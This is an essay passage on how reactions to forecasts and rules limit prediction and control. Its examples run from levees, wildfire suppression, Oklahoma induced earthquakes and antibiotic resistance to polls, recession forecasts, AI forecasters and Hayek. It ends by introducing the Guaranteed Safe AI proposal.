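A forecaster can rely on old data when people have already lived under something close to the new rule, or when the change is so small and brief that they have no reason to revise their expectations. For example, a central bank can be fairly confident about the effects of raising its interest rate by a quarter of a point more than usual. Forecasters can also predict the effects of a larger change if the authorities announce it, people believe them, and earlier announcements show how people respond. Forecasts are also more reliable when adapting is difficult or brings people little benefit.

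The riskiest policies are those that work only as long as people don't adapt, such as holding unemployment below the level at which inflation is steady. Rules that reward a reported number are nearly as risky, since it is often easier to change the report than the thing it measures. Forecasts are also unreliable when the old rule prevented the behaviour in question. Nobody has ever robbed the American gold reserve at Fort Knox, so its records show no connection between the number of guards and the number of robberies, and they can't be used to predict what thieves would do if the guards left.

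Early results can also mislead. In the inflation example, the first year went as the economist had forecast. A government that looked only at inflation and unemployment would have learned of its mistake a year later, when inflation reached 4%. If it had also asked people what inflation they expected, it would have seen expected inflation rise from 2% to 3% before then.

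## Do interventions in physical systems have the same problem?

Physical interventions also have effects that nobody predicted, but the usual cause is ignorance of the system, not people's reactions to the plan. Levees made floods on the Mississippi larger, firefighting let fuel build up in American forests, and wastewater wells in Oklahoma set off hundreds of earthquakes a year. In each case researchers later worked out much of what went wrong, and in Oklahoma the earthquakes became far rarer once companies injected less water. This supports the fourth step of the argument, that physical systems do not depend on the forecasts and rules in use. But the step fails wherever people can learn of an intervention and change its result, as they can with many physical projects.

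### Announcing a plan and then dropping it

One way to sort systems is by whether announcing an intervention changes them even if no one carries it out. If engineers announce a new levee and don't build it, the river flows as it did before. The announcement does not act on the river, and because the river follows fixed laws, the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

Suppose a hospital announces that it will switch to a new antibiotic but keeps using the old one. The announcement has no effect on the bacteria on its wards, because bacteria evolve in response to the drugs they are exposed to. If the hospital does switch, the few bacteria that can survive the new drug will multiply, and after some years the drug may cure fewer patients.

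If a central bank announces that it will stop rescuing banks and then reverses the decision, depositors may already have withdrawn their money from the weaker banks. Depositors act on their beliefs about the intervention, so it can have effects before it begins, or even if it never does.

### Higher floods between the levees

Until 1927 the American government relied almost entirely on levees to control floods on the lower Mississippi. A flood that year overwhelmed them, and the system now also has spillways and a shortened, straightened channel with concrete banks. These works protect farms and towns, but the levees can also make a flood travel downstream faster and reach a higher peak, because they keep the river from spreading across its plain, where some of the water would be stored.

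Gauge records on the Mississippi go back only to the late nineteenth century, so they provide little information about floods before the engineering began. In *Climatic control of Mississippi River flood hazard amplified by river engineering*, Munoz, Giosan and colleagues (2018) reconstructed earlier floods from lake sediment and tree rings. Large floods leave coarse sediment in lakes that were once bends of the river, and trees that stand in floodwater grow abnormal rings. They found that the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, was 20% larger (±7 percentage points) in 1897–2015 than in 1500–1800.

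Munoz and colleagues estimated the effect of climate from the relation between flood size and Atlantic sea temperatures before 1800. By this estimate, climate alone would have made the 100-year flood 5% larger, plus or minus 6 percentage points. They attribute the other three quarters of the increase to human changes, mainly the engineering. That share is uncertain, because sea temperatures account for only about a third of the variation in early floods. If climate had added 11%, the top of the margin of error, human changes would explain less than half of the increase. Other researchers have disputed how much the engineering matters.

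Still, people who study rivers have an advantage over economists. Munoz and colleagues measured how the amount of coarse sediment left by modern floods varied with the floods' size, and used that relation to estimate the size of floods in the 1600s. They could do this because sand settles out of water the same way under any flood policy. An economist who estimated people's spending habits under one policy and applied them to another would be making the mistake Lucas described.

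### Forests that stopped burning

Before 1900, fires in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico were frequent and mostly mild. They cleared dead wood and small trees and scarred the large trees without killing them. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) uses the scars at 110 sites to date 102 large fires between 1508 and 1899. The fires were typically three years apart and never more than 12 years apart. Then livestock ate the grass that had carried the flames, settlers displaced the Indigenous people who had set fires deliberately, and the authorities began to put fires out. After 1899 there was no significant fire for 78 years.

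Since 1995, fires that kill most or all of the trees have burned a quarter of the landscape. To test whether this could have happened before, Wion and colleagues placed burned patches of the modern size at random over the old sites. On average, the patches destroyed 38% of the sites in a 30-year period, and no arrangement left all of them intact. If fires like these had been common in earlier centuries, the scarred trees would not have survived.

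The fuel build-up is easy to measure. In forests that once burned often, North (2022) found six to seven times as many trees per acre in 2011 as in 1911, and the trees were on average half the size. Today's fires kill unusually many trees, though the area they burn is normal by historical standards. According to *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests* (2025), 6% of the sites in a continental network burned in the "record" fire year of 2020, which was the historical average, whereas 29% burned in 1748. A warmer, drier climate is responsible for part of the severity, so fire suppression isn't the only cause.

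Firefighting also changes which fires people see. Suppose lightning starts 180 mild fires and 20 severe ones, and crews put out 95% of the mild fires but only 20% of the severe ones. That leaves 9 mild and 16 severe fires, so the share of severe fires rises from 10% to 64% even though no extra fuel has built up. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues call this the "suppression bias" in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe* (2024). They simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions, changing only how hard crews fought them. The heaviest suppression raised average severity by the same amount as 102 years of a drying climate. It reduced the total area burned, but as the climate dried, that area doubled every 14 years instead of every 39.

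These figures come from a model, and they are hard to check because almost every landscape has some firefighting. But a forester in 1930 could have seen the fuel accumulating by counting young trees, and counting them would not have changed how they grew.

### Earthquakes in Oklahoma

Oil wells in Oklahoma bring up large amounts of salt water, which companies pump into a deep layer of rock called the Arbuckle Group. The Arbuckle seemed ideal because it took in so much water with so little rise in pressure, but the pressure spread down into older rock and reduced the friction on existing faults. Murray, Brooks and colleagues (2023) report in *Oklahoma's coordinated response to more than a decade of elevated seismicity* that the state averaged about two earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more from 1961 to 2008. There were 20 in 2009 and 901 in 2015.

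Regulators began to limit injection in 2015, and low oil prices reduced it further. The number of earthquakes fell to 619 in 2016, 302 in 2017 and 29 in 2021.

Langenbruch, Weingarten and Zoback (2018), in *Physics-based forecasting of man-made earthquake hazards in Oklahoma and Kansas*, describe the relation by the formula

R = (dP/dt)² × 10^(Σ − bM).

R is the monthly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more at a given place, and dP/dt is how fast the pressure there is rising. Σ reflects how many faults the pressure reaches and how close they are to slipping, and b is how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. Because dP/dt is squared, halving it cuts the number of earthquakes by 75%. By early 2018 injection was about half its peak, and earthquakes had fallen by about 80%.

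Langenbruch and colleagues report that if they had set Σ from earthquakes up to the end of 2011, the model would still have predicted the rise, the peak and the fall. It would have used data from years of growing injection to predict what happened after the limits took effect. According to the Lucas critique, that kind of prediction should be hard with people. But this test is easier than it sounds, because they chose the permeability of the deep rock to match the observed timing of the earthquakes and found the squared relation in data that ran to 2017.

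Forecasts did fairly well. In 2016, Langenbruch and Zoback predicted that earthquakes would decline significantly and return to their historical level in about five years (Stanford News, 2016). Five years later, they had fallen by 97% from their peak to 29 a year, still far above the historical level of two. In 2018, Langenbruch and colleagues forecast about 190 earthquakes for that year, 130 for 2019 and 100 for 2020 in an area that included part of Kansas. Oklahoma alone had 195, 65 and 39. They had assumed that injection would stay constant, so a further fall in injection might explain some of the error in the last two years.

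The limits were only one reason for the decline. *Growth and stabilization of induced seismicity rates during long-term, low-pressure fluid injection* finds that the number of earthquakes for a given amount of injected water tends to level off even without intervention, although cutting injection makes earthquakes fall sooner and further. The depth of the wells also mattered. Regulators had companies fill the bottoms of some wells with cement so that the water went into shallower rock. *Reduced injection rates and shallower depths mitigated induced seismicity in Oklahoma* (Skoumal, Barbour and colleagues, 2024) models what would have happened without the cement. Its main result, as reported in the Seismological Society of America's *Plugged Wells and Reduced Injection Lower Induced Earthquake Rates in Oklahoma* (2024), is that earthquakes in 2024 would have been about 4.4 times as frequent.

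Some effects last longer than people first expected. Pollyea, Chapman and colleagues (2019) found in *High density oilfield wastewater disposal causes deeper, stronger, and more persistent earthquakes* that the wastewater keeps sinking because it is denser than the fluid already in the rock. It may raise the pressure below some wells for more than ten years after companies cut back on disposal, which could be one reason the earthquakes hadn't returned to their old level by 2021.

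All of these were discoveries about rock and water, and they stayed true after scientists published them. Oil companies in Texas might act differently because of what happened in Oklahoma, but the faults there still respond to injection the way they did before.

### Weather

More measurement doesn't always help much, even when the laws are known. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while and then became completely different.

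Suppose small errors in a weather model double every two days. After 20 days they are about a thousand times as large. Making the original measurements ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by less than a week. A forecaster can keep improving her measurements, but each extra day of forecast takes more effort than the last.

A weather forecaster's prediction doesn't change the weather. If she announces rain for Saturday, people may stay away from the beach, but the chance of rain stays the same. She doesn't have to find a forecast that will still be correct after people react to it, and she can compare thousands of old forecasts with what happened without accounting for how the public reacted.

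Controlling a system is harder than forecasting it. Seeding a cloud today may change the weather a month from now, but nobody can predict whether it will cause a storm or prevent one. Weather doesn't react to forecasts, but we still can't control it that far ahead by choosing actions for their predicted consequences. So a system's not reacting to forecasts isn't enough to make control reliable.

### Bacteria that have not read the plan

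Kreider and colleagues compare fire suppression to over-prescribing antibiotics because both remove the mild cases and leave the ones hardest to treat. Bacteria also pass on the traits that helped them survive, which fires can't do.

Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria and one in a hundred million has a mutation that protects it from a drug. About ten survive the treatment. If the patient's immune system doesn't kill them, they multiply, and the next person to catch the infection gets a resistant strain. A doctor whose records show that the drug cures 95% of patients will then overestimate its chance of working. In Lucas's notation, the cure rate θ depends on the prescribing rule λ, just as people's inflation forecasts depended on the central bank's rule. Methicillin came into use in Britain in 1959, and doctors there reported resistant staphylococci just two years later.

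Bacteria can therefore upset predictions in two of the ways that people do. They adapt to a standing rule, and they respond in ways that don't appear in past data. Only reacting to the forecast or the announcement itself requires beliefs, and bacteria don't react this way. Because data from an earlier rule can mislead us about bacteria too, the argument's third step is weaker as a way of setting people apart.

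Bacteria are easier to plan against than people because they have no beliefs. If mutations that protect against a second drug are equally rare and occur independently, only one bacterium in ten thousand trillion will have both. About one in ten million infections of a billion bacteria would contain such a bacterium. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. Some bacteria resist a new drug from the start, because they have been exposed to a similar one or picked up a gene from another species. But a laboratory can test a sample for this without changing how the bacteria in the hospital respond to the drug. By contrast, when a government tries out a new tax in one town, accountants everywhere else have time to study it.

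### Houses behind the levee

People often respond to a physical intervention in ways that change its results. Suppose a levee reduces the chance of a flood in a valley from one in ten a year to one in a hundred, and a flood would destroy $10 million of property. Expected damage falls from $1 million a year to $100,000. Families and businesses now think the valley is safe and build there. Once a flood would destroy $100 million of property, expected damage is back to $1 million a year. If upstream levees have also raised the chance of a flood to one in fifty, expected damage reaches that level with only $50 million of property at risk.

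Planners could have badly misjudged the damage even if the hydraulic model correctly predicted the levee's effect on the water. The American geographer Gilbert White described this pattern in the 1940s. It is plausible that levees encourage building on the land they protect, but the size of that effect is harder to establish than the levee's effect on the river. Engineers tend to build levees where towns are already growing, so some of the new houses would have been built anyway. To measure the effect, researchers need similar land without a levee, but the most valuable land is the most likely to get one. The new building also has benefits, since people gain from living and working there.

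Wildfire policy may have a similar effect on public opinion. Since crews put out most mild fires, the fires people experience are mainly severe ones. Kreider and colleagues argue that this makes the public less willing to let mild fires burn, which leads to more suppression. This is plausible, but their simulation didn't include voters, so it doesn't test the claim.

Oklahoma provides more direct evidence. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that some operators there had evaded the limits on injection by moving to other areas or by plugging their wells back to shallower rock. The shallower wells probably did no harm, given what Skoumal and colleagues found about depth, but moving the water elsewhere could have moved the earthquakes as well. The report doesn't give the number of operators who did either, and the large fall in earthquakes suggests that evasion did not stop the policy from working.

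Each of these effects depends on what people learn about the intervention. Families must see or hear of the levee, and well operators must know the limits. The physical model leaves out what people learn, and a better survey of the river bed or the faults would not add it.

### A missile, an asteroid and a snow leopard

Merton had claimed that predictions alter events in this way only in human affairs. In 1956 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum offered a guided missile as a counterexample. A computer predicts that the missile will miss its target on its present course and sends it new instructions, and the missile turns and hits the target. Grünbaum asked how this differed in principle from wheat growers changing their plans because of an economist's forecast.

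Buck answered in 1963 that the missile obeys orders, whereas the growers act on beliefs. Grünbaum replied that he had been criticising Merton's account, not Buck's. Buck concluded that they were engaged in "a polite exercise of talking past each other", and Harel agrees. Buck's definition required social actors with beliefs, so it excluded the missile from the start.

Harel rejects the claim that reactions to predictions affect only the predictions of the social sciences. His first example is an asteroid that an engineer diverts after reading a physicist's forecast. His second is the snow leopard, which zoologists some decades ago expected to die out soon. Governments and charities responded with conservation work, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped listing the species as endangered. In both examples, people who read the forecast changed the outcome, even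 though the asteroid and the leopards did not themselves react to it.

The snow leopard's new listing is weaker evidence than Harel suggests, since it relied partly on revised population estimates. He also doesn't show that the species would have died out without the conservation work. But he needs only one clear case, and there are plenty. For example, geologists' findings about wastewater injection helped persuade Oklahoma officials to limit it, which reduced the earthquakes there.

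The other claim is that such reactions happen only where people are involved. Harel thinks this is true today, because people are the only agents known to act on beliefs in pursuit of goals. He sees no reason why it must stay true, and he mentions animals, aliens, robots and advanced AI systems as possible exceptions. So he draws the line at agents and not at people or at the social sciences. (His weak, strong and vicious reactions all fall on the agents' side of it.)

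Harel also describes a social forecast that changes its own result whether or not anyone believes it. A scholar predicts how many articles certain open journals will publish. His prediction would have been one too high, but he publishes it as an article in one of those journals, which makes it correct. Harel doesn't count this as a reaction, since nobody acted on what the prediction said. The effect is also harmless to forecasters, who only have to count their own articles.

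### Where people can change the result

The missile's designers wrote the program that turns a predicted miss into a change of course, so they can include its response in their calculations. For a controller, this knowledge matters more than the missile's lack of beliefs. A trading program that buys whenever a forecast rises may have no beliefs either, but a forecaster who has never seen its code would have as much trouble with it as with a human trader. A reaction is difficult to account for when it depends on the content of the forecast or rule in a way the controller doesn't know.

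It is therefore more useful to look at the path from an action to its outcome than to call the whole domain social or physical. The controller can ask whether anyone along that path will learn of the forecast or rule and have the means, the time and a reason to change the result. If nobody will, the outcome does not depend on the forecast or rule in the way the argument describes, even if it concerns people. For example, publishing a forecast of how many residents will turn 65 next year hardly changes that number.

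The same physical intervention may or may not have this problem, depending on what it has to achieve. A dam operator who has to keep a river below the top of a levee for six hours can leave people out of her model. If she has to keep flood damage low for thirty years, she needs to include them, because they have time to build on the floodplain.

The fourth step is therefore too broad, but a narrower version still holds. Outcomes are independent of a forecast or rule to the extent that nobody who learns of it can change them in time. This is more often true of rivers and rocks than of banks and elections, so predicted consequences tend to be a weaker means of control over social outcomes than over physical ones. Control isn't always better in physical systems, though, because chaos and evolution can also make it fail.

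Where people affect a physical system at only one point, a controller can predict their behavior separately from the physical response. In Oklahoma, geologists can forecast how many earthquakes a given amount of injected water will cause. A separate forecast is needed for how much water companies will inject, and where, under a particular limit. It has to allow for oil prices and for operators who look for ways around the rule. If there are more earthquakes than predicted, comparing the actual injection with the predicted injection will show which forecast was wrong.

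## Do stable social statistics make social outcomes predictable?

Stable statistics make some social totals predictable, often to within a few per cent, but they are much less useful for predicting what one person will do or when a trend will break. Forecasters do well with a country's yearly deaths, its trade with its neighbours and its election results a few days ahead, but badly with recessions. The successes show that people are not inherently unpredictable, but they depend on conditions that a controller can disrupt by acting on the statistics.

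### Crimes, deaths and trade

In the 1820s the French government began to publish national figures on crime, and the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet was struck by how little they changed. The courts tried 6,988 people for serious crimes in 1826, 6,929 in 1827, 7,396 in 1828 and 7,373 in 1829. Juries convicted 61% or 62% of them every year. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, found that suicide rates were similarly steady. In the late 1860s Denmark recorded 277 suicides a year per million inhabitants and Italy 30. About ten years later the figures were 255 and 38.

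Deaths from all causes are even steadier. The United States had 2.71 million in 2015, then 2.74, 2.81, 2.84 and 2.85 million in the next four years. A forecast that repeated the previous year's figure would have been wrong by less than 3% each time. Life insurers rely on mortality tables, which give the probability of dying at each age. For adults, that probability doubles about every eight years.

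Trade between two countries follows a rule that economists call the gravity relation, because it resembles Newton's law:

T = G × Y₁ × Y₂ / D^0.9.

T is the trade between the countries, Y₁ and Y₂ are their national incomes, D is the distance between them and G is a constant. In 2008 Anne-Célia Disdier and Keith Head collected 1,467 estimates of the exponent on distance. The average was about 0.9, so doubling the distance cuts trade by a little under half. Nine in ten estimates were between about 0.3 and 1.6, so it is much more certain that trade falls with distance than exactly how fast it falls.

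### Why the totals hold

Averaging accounts for part of this. Suppose a bank has a million depositors, and on any given day each has a 1% chance of withdrawing her savings for some private reason, such as buying a car. The bank can expect 10,000 withdrawals a day. If the depositors decide independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. The total will nearly always be between 9,700 and 10,300, so the bank can plan for it without knowing which depositors will come.

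Averaging removes the differences between individuals, but it doesn't keep the underlying chance at 1%. In the most stable examples, that chance depends on things people can't easily change. Bodies age at much the same rate whatever actuaries publish. Households can't import more than they can pay for, so small economies trade less than large ones, and a long voyage costs more than a short one. Some management scholars hold that economists have made people more selfish by describing them as selfish. In reply, *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics* makes a similar argument about theories, that objective reality and human nature limit how far a false one can make itself true.

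Forecasts based on stable social statistics also succeed partly because nobody gains by proving them wrong. A thief doesn't care whether this year's total of thefts matches last year's, and if he did, he could change it only slightly. Moriarty, by contrast, had both a reason to prove Holmes's prediction wrong and the power to do it.

Quetelet's figures are less steady than they look. If about 7,000 people a year had ended up in court independently of one another, the total would typically have changed by about 120 from one year to the next. Between 1827 and 1828 it rose by 467. Something must have affected many people at once, perhaps higher bread prices or stricter policing. In the 1870s the German statistician Wilhelm Lexis ran this kind of test on many series of social statistics and found that nearly all of them varied more than independent choices would. The proportion of boys among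 newborns was a rare exception.

### When people act together

Even a weak connection between people's choices can undo the averaging. Let ρ be the correlation between any two depositors' decisions. The standard deviation of the number who withdraw is then

√(n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]),

where n is the number of depositors and p is each one's chance of withdrawing. If ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation for the million depositors rises from about 100 to about 10,000, which is as large as the expected total. Having more depositors no longer helps, because the standard deviation now grows in proportion to their number.

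A bank could easily overlook a correlation of 0.01 between its depositors' withdrawals. Such a correlation would arise, for example, if depositors acted independently on almost every day but all withdrew together on one day in 10,000. There is about an even chance that 20 years of daily records would contain no such day, and the records would then look like those of a safe bank. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits.

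People's outcomes can become correlated even when their beliefs play no part. American deaths rose by 19% in 2020, to 3.38 million, because a virus raised the risk for millions of people in the same months. A bank run is reflexive because depositors' decisions become correlated when they hear the same news and worry about one another. The excess deaths of 2020 were partly reflexive too, since people who read the forecasts stayed at home, but a virus can make an actuary's averages unreliable even if nobody reads a forecast.

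### Polls in the last week

Polls come fairly close to election results months in advance, even though voters talk to one another, watch the same debates and read the polls. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space* (2018), compared more than 30,000 national polls with the results of 351 elections in 45 countries. The average of the polls missed a party's share of the vote by about four percentage points six months before an election and by about three points fifty days before.

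Polls from the final week before 220 elections in 32 countries had an average error of about two points. The error was 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s and has been 2.0 since 2000. It did not grow even though the share of people who agree to answer telephone surveys fell from more than a third to less than a tenth in twenty years. Pollsters seem to have made up for the lower response rate by weighting their samples and running more polls.

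This is good evidence that voters' reactions to published polls are usually small, and it agrees with the turnout experiments. But a poll taken three days before an election is closer to a measurement than to a forecast. Most respondents have already decided, and their answers reflect any influence that friends, debates and earlier polls had on them.

Vote shares are fairly predictable, but the winner, which matters more for most purposes, often isn't, because an error of two points can be too large. For parties with at least a fifth of the vote, the average error was 2.3 points. A poll that overstates one large party by that much and understates its rival by the same amount is wrong about the lead by 4.6 points, and many elections are closer than that. Parties that fall behind change their policies and leaders to catch up, which tends to keep elections close.

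Jennings and Wlezien knew the sample size of each poll in 16 countries. Random sampling alone would have produced an average error of 0.7 points, but the actual average was 1.8. Much of the difference probably comes from errors that pollsters share, for instance when the same kind of voter refuses to talk to any of them. Averaging more polls doesn't remove these shared errors.

### Families, attitudes and recessions

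Forecasts can be poor even when nobody could have reacted to them. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age 9. They also had the actual outcomes for half the families.

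The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for a team that predicts the average for every family and 1 for a team that is always right. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average, and 0.05 means it was less than 3% smaller. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that they had all found roughly all the predictive information in the data.

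Interviewers had recorded the outcomes before any team made a prediction, so no family could have changed its behaviour in response. The errors must come from noise, missing information or complexity. Totals can still be steady despite these errors. If 6% of 10,000 such families are evicted each year, a city can budget for 600 evictions, give or take about 24, without being able to predict which families will be evicted. This total is little help to a court or a child-protection office that decides about one family at a time.

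National averages can be hard to forecast too. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) had 86 teams of social scientists predict twelve American monthly averages from May 2020 to April 2021, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. It compared their forecasts with three naive methods: repeating the historical average, assuming random steps from the latest value and extending a straight line. The scientists beat all three methods for only one of the twelve averages. In a second round six months later, 120 teams with newer data beat all three for five. Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than 802 members of the public, although they did better on four averages.

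Americans' attitudes probably changed because of that year's pandemic, mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd and presidential election, each of which affected millions of people at once. The forecasts did not cause the change, since almost no Americans had heard of them. The naive methods did well, which suggests that such averages usually move slowly. In ordinary times it is hard to forecast better than by repeating last month's figure, but few people know in advance when those times will end.

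Recessions are a better place to look for reflexivity, because governments, central banks and firms all read economic forecasts. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years studied. In April of the year before, the average private forecast predicted falling output in only 5 of those 153 cases. By October of the recession year, it did so in 118. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were no better.

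If warnings had led governments to prevent recessions, many forecast recessions would never have happened. There were 8 such false alarms in the April forecasts, so at most 8 recessions were forecast and then averted, while forecasters missed 148 that did happen. Some successes may be missing from this count, because a forecaster who expects the central bank to prevent a recession won't predict one, but that can't explain the misses. Optimistic forecasts probably didn't cause the recessions either, because forecasts made in April of the year before were almost the same for recession years as for other years.

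The count makes forecasters look somewhat more ignorant than they are. A forecaster who sees a 70% chance of 3% growth and a 30% chance of a 3% fall will publish the average, 1.2% growth, even though she is worried about a recession. But most of these forecasters had not lowered their figures even that far a year ahead. They also missed booms. An and colleagues take this as a sign that the forecasters lacked information, since they are unlikely to have been afraid to announce good news.

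### Weather forecasts keep improving

For several decades, weather forecasters have extended their range by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Economists have made less progress in predicting recessions. In forecasts made in April of the year before, they missed all 70 recessions in the earlier part of An and colleagues' sample and 78 of the 83 in the later part. They did get better at recognising recessions that had already begun.

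AI has sped up progress in weather forecasting. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. A year later, DeepMind's GenCast beat the centre's probability forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures. The centre has run its own AI model alongside the physical one since February 2025. These models learn from about four decades of past weather. This works because the air obeys the same physical laws now as it did in 1985, regardless of what was forecast.

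Weather does not react to forecasts, and meteorologists have more data. They receive millions of measurements a day and can check every forecast within two weeks, whereas An and colleagues had 153 recessions to study in 23 years. AI weather models are also less reliable in conditions outside their training data. In a 2025 comparison, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that the European physical model was still better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which the AI models tended to underestimate. An economist whose data all come from one policy rule has a similar problem when conditions change, but her own advice may have caused the change.

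### AI forecasters catch up with people

The best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as highly skilled people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

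ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that they had worked largely alone in 2024, although they do better in teams. The Metaculus comparison doesn't require extrapolation from old forecasts, because its professionals answer the same new questions as the programs each season.

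Earlier claims that AI had caught up often relied on tests with questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 other works, gives little weight to such tests because the answers may have been in the model's training data or search results.

Matching the best human forecasters does not mean that events have become predictable. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and entrants see the current price. *The copier line* (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than this score. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although the superforecasters and one AI system, Cassi, passed a less strict test.

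Much of AI systems' success at forecasting comes from how much they can read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, describes a program that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Reading more helps when a forecast is poor because information is missing. It helps less when the outcome depends on how people will respond to something new, and it doesn't help at all with pure noise.

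It could also make forecasters' errors more alike. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market odds. If many forecasters copy the same odds, averaging their forecasts adds little, just as averaging polls that share a mistake does little to correct it. The Federal Reserve also watches those odds and generally prefers not to surprise investors, so odds that strongly favor one decision may help bring it about, and the forecast would then be accurate partly because of its own influence.

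### Stable numbers that move when someone uses them

The conviction rate that impressed Quetelet changed as soon as the law did. Until 1831 a French jury could convict with seven votes out of twelve. When the law began to require eight, the rate fell from 61% to about 54%. An official who had counted the seven-to-five verdicts could have predicted this fall well by subtracting them from the convictions. The next year a new law let juries lighten a sentence by finding extenuating circumstances, and the rate rose to about 59%. Some jurors had probably been acquitting guilty people to spare them a harsh penalty, but past conviction rates did not show how many.

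A statistic can also mislead a controller because people choose whether to be part of it. In the later eighteenth century the French crown sold life annuities, which paid a fixed sum each year for as long as a named person lived. The price was the same whatever that person's age. If an annuity costs 100 livres and pays 10 a year, the crown pays out 200 livres for someone who lives another 20 years and 550 for someone who lives another 55. Bankers in Geneva bought annuities on the lives of young girls who had survived smallpox and came from healthy families. Nobody's chance of dying changed, but the people named in the annuities were no longer typical of the population.

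A relation can fail as a means of control even when nobody reacts to it. In 2000 the economist Andrew Rose used the gravity relation to show that countries sharing a currency traded more than three times as much with one another as countries that didn't. Most estimates of how much the euro increased trade in its early years were between 5% and 15%. Many of the countries in Rose's data that shared a currency were small, poor or former colonies, and probably had other reasons to trade with each other. His comparison described them correctly, but it was a poor guide to how much trade France and Germany would gain by adopting the same currency.

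### Hayek on patterns and particulars

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) argued that social scientists can predict general patterns but not particular events. He compared society to a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find these things out. A spectator who knows the rules can still say what kinds of moves to expect.

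He borrowed a distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver. In "unorganized complexity", statistics can replace knowledge of individuals because the result depends only on how common each kind of element is. In "organized complexity", the result also depends on how the elements are connected. Ordinary bank withdrawals are an example of the first, and a bank run is an example of the second, because two banks with otherwise identical depositors may fare differently if the depositors of one all know each other.

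Hayek thought social forecasts fail because the important facts are too many and too scattered to collect, a problem he also saw in much of biology. The families study supports him, since nearly 13,000 facts about each family were not enough. The difficulty of beating market prices also supports him, since he regarded prices as a way of combining knowledge that no single person has. If he is right, control through predicted consequences would be weaker in society even if every forecast were secret, because the problem doesn't depend on people reacting to forecasts.

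But Hayek distinguishes too sharply between patterns and particulars. A national election is a particular event with many connected participants, and pollsters predict its numbers to within about two points. They don't need the full information about each voter that Hayek thought necessary, because they can wait until voters have influenced one another and then ask a sample of them. Economists often can't do the same, because a firm asked in April may not know whether it will be laying off workers a year later.

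Pattern predictions can also be too vague to test. Hayek warned in the lecture that the policy of raising demand was likely to make large-scale unemployment inevitable later. In the early 1980s unemployment peaked at 10.8% in the United States and passed 11% in Britain. But he had given no date or size, and most economists blame that unemployment on the high interest rates that central banks used to bring down inflation.

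Hayek advised acting less like a craftsman shaping an object and more like a gardener, who provides the conditions in which plants grow. Deposit insurance is a good example, although he didn't use it. Regulators can't predict the day of a bank run, but they know that people run when they fear that others will get to the money first. In 1933 about 4,000 American banks failed or suspended payments. The next year, with federal insurance in place, nine insured banks failed. Insurance wasn't the only reason for the drop, since many of the weakest banks had already closed, but it gives small depositors little reason to care what the others are doing. It offered less protection against a run at Silicon Valley Bank, where about 94% of deposits by value were above the insured limit.

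## Can an AI system be kept safe by predicting the social harm of its actions?

Predicting harm can keep an AI system safe where people have little chance to respond to what the system does. Where they can respond, it works only if the system's model includes their actual response as a possibility and the system blocks actions when it is unsure. The most detailed proposal would make an AI system report honestly what its data imply, but data collected before the system was in use may contain little about how people will respond to it. The alternatives avoid parts of this problem, usually by giving up some usefulness or speed.

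### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to move from trial and error to calculation, as bridge engineers did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4% a decade once engineers had a better theory. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day. Their alternative, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

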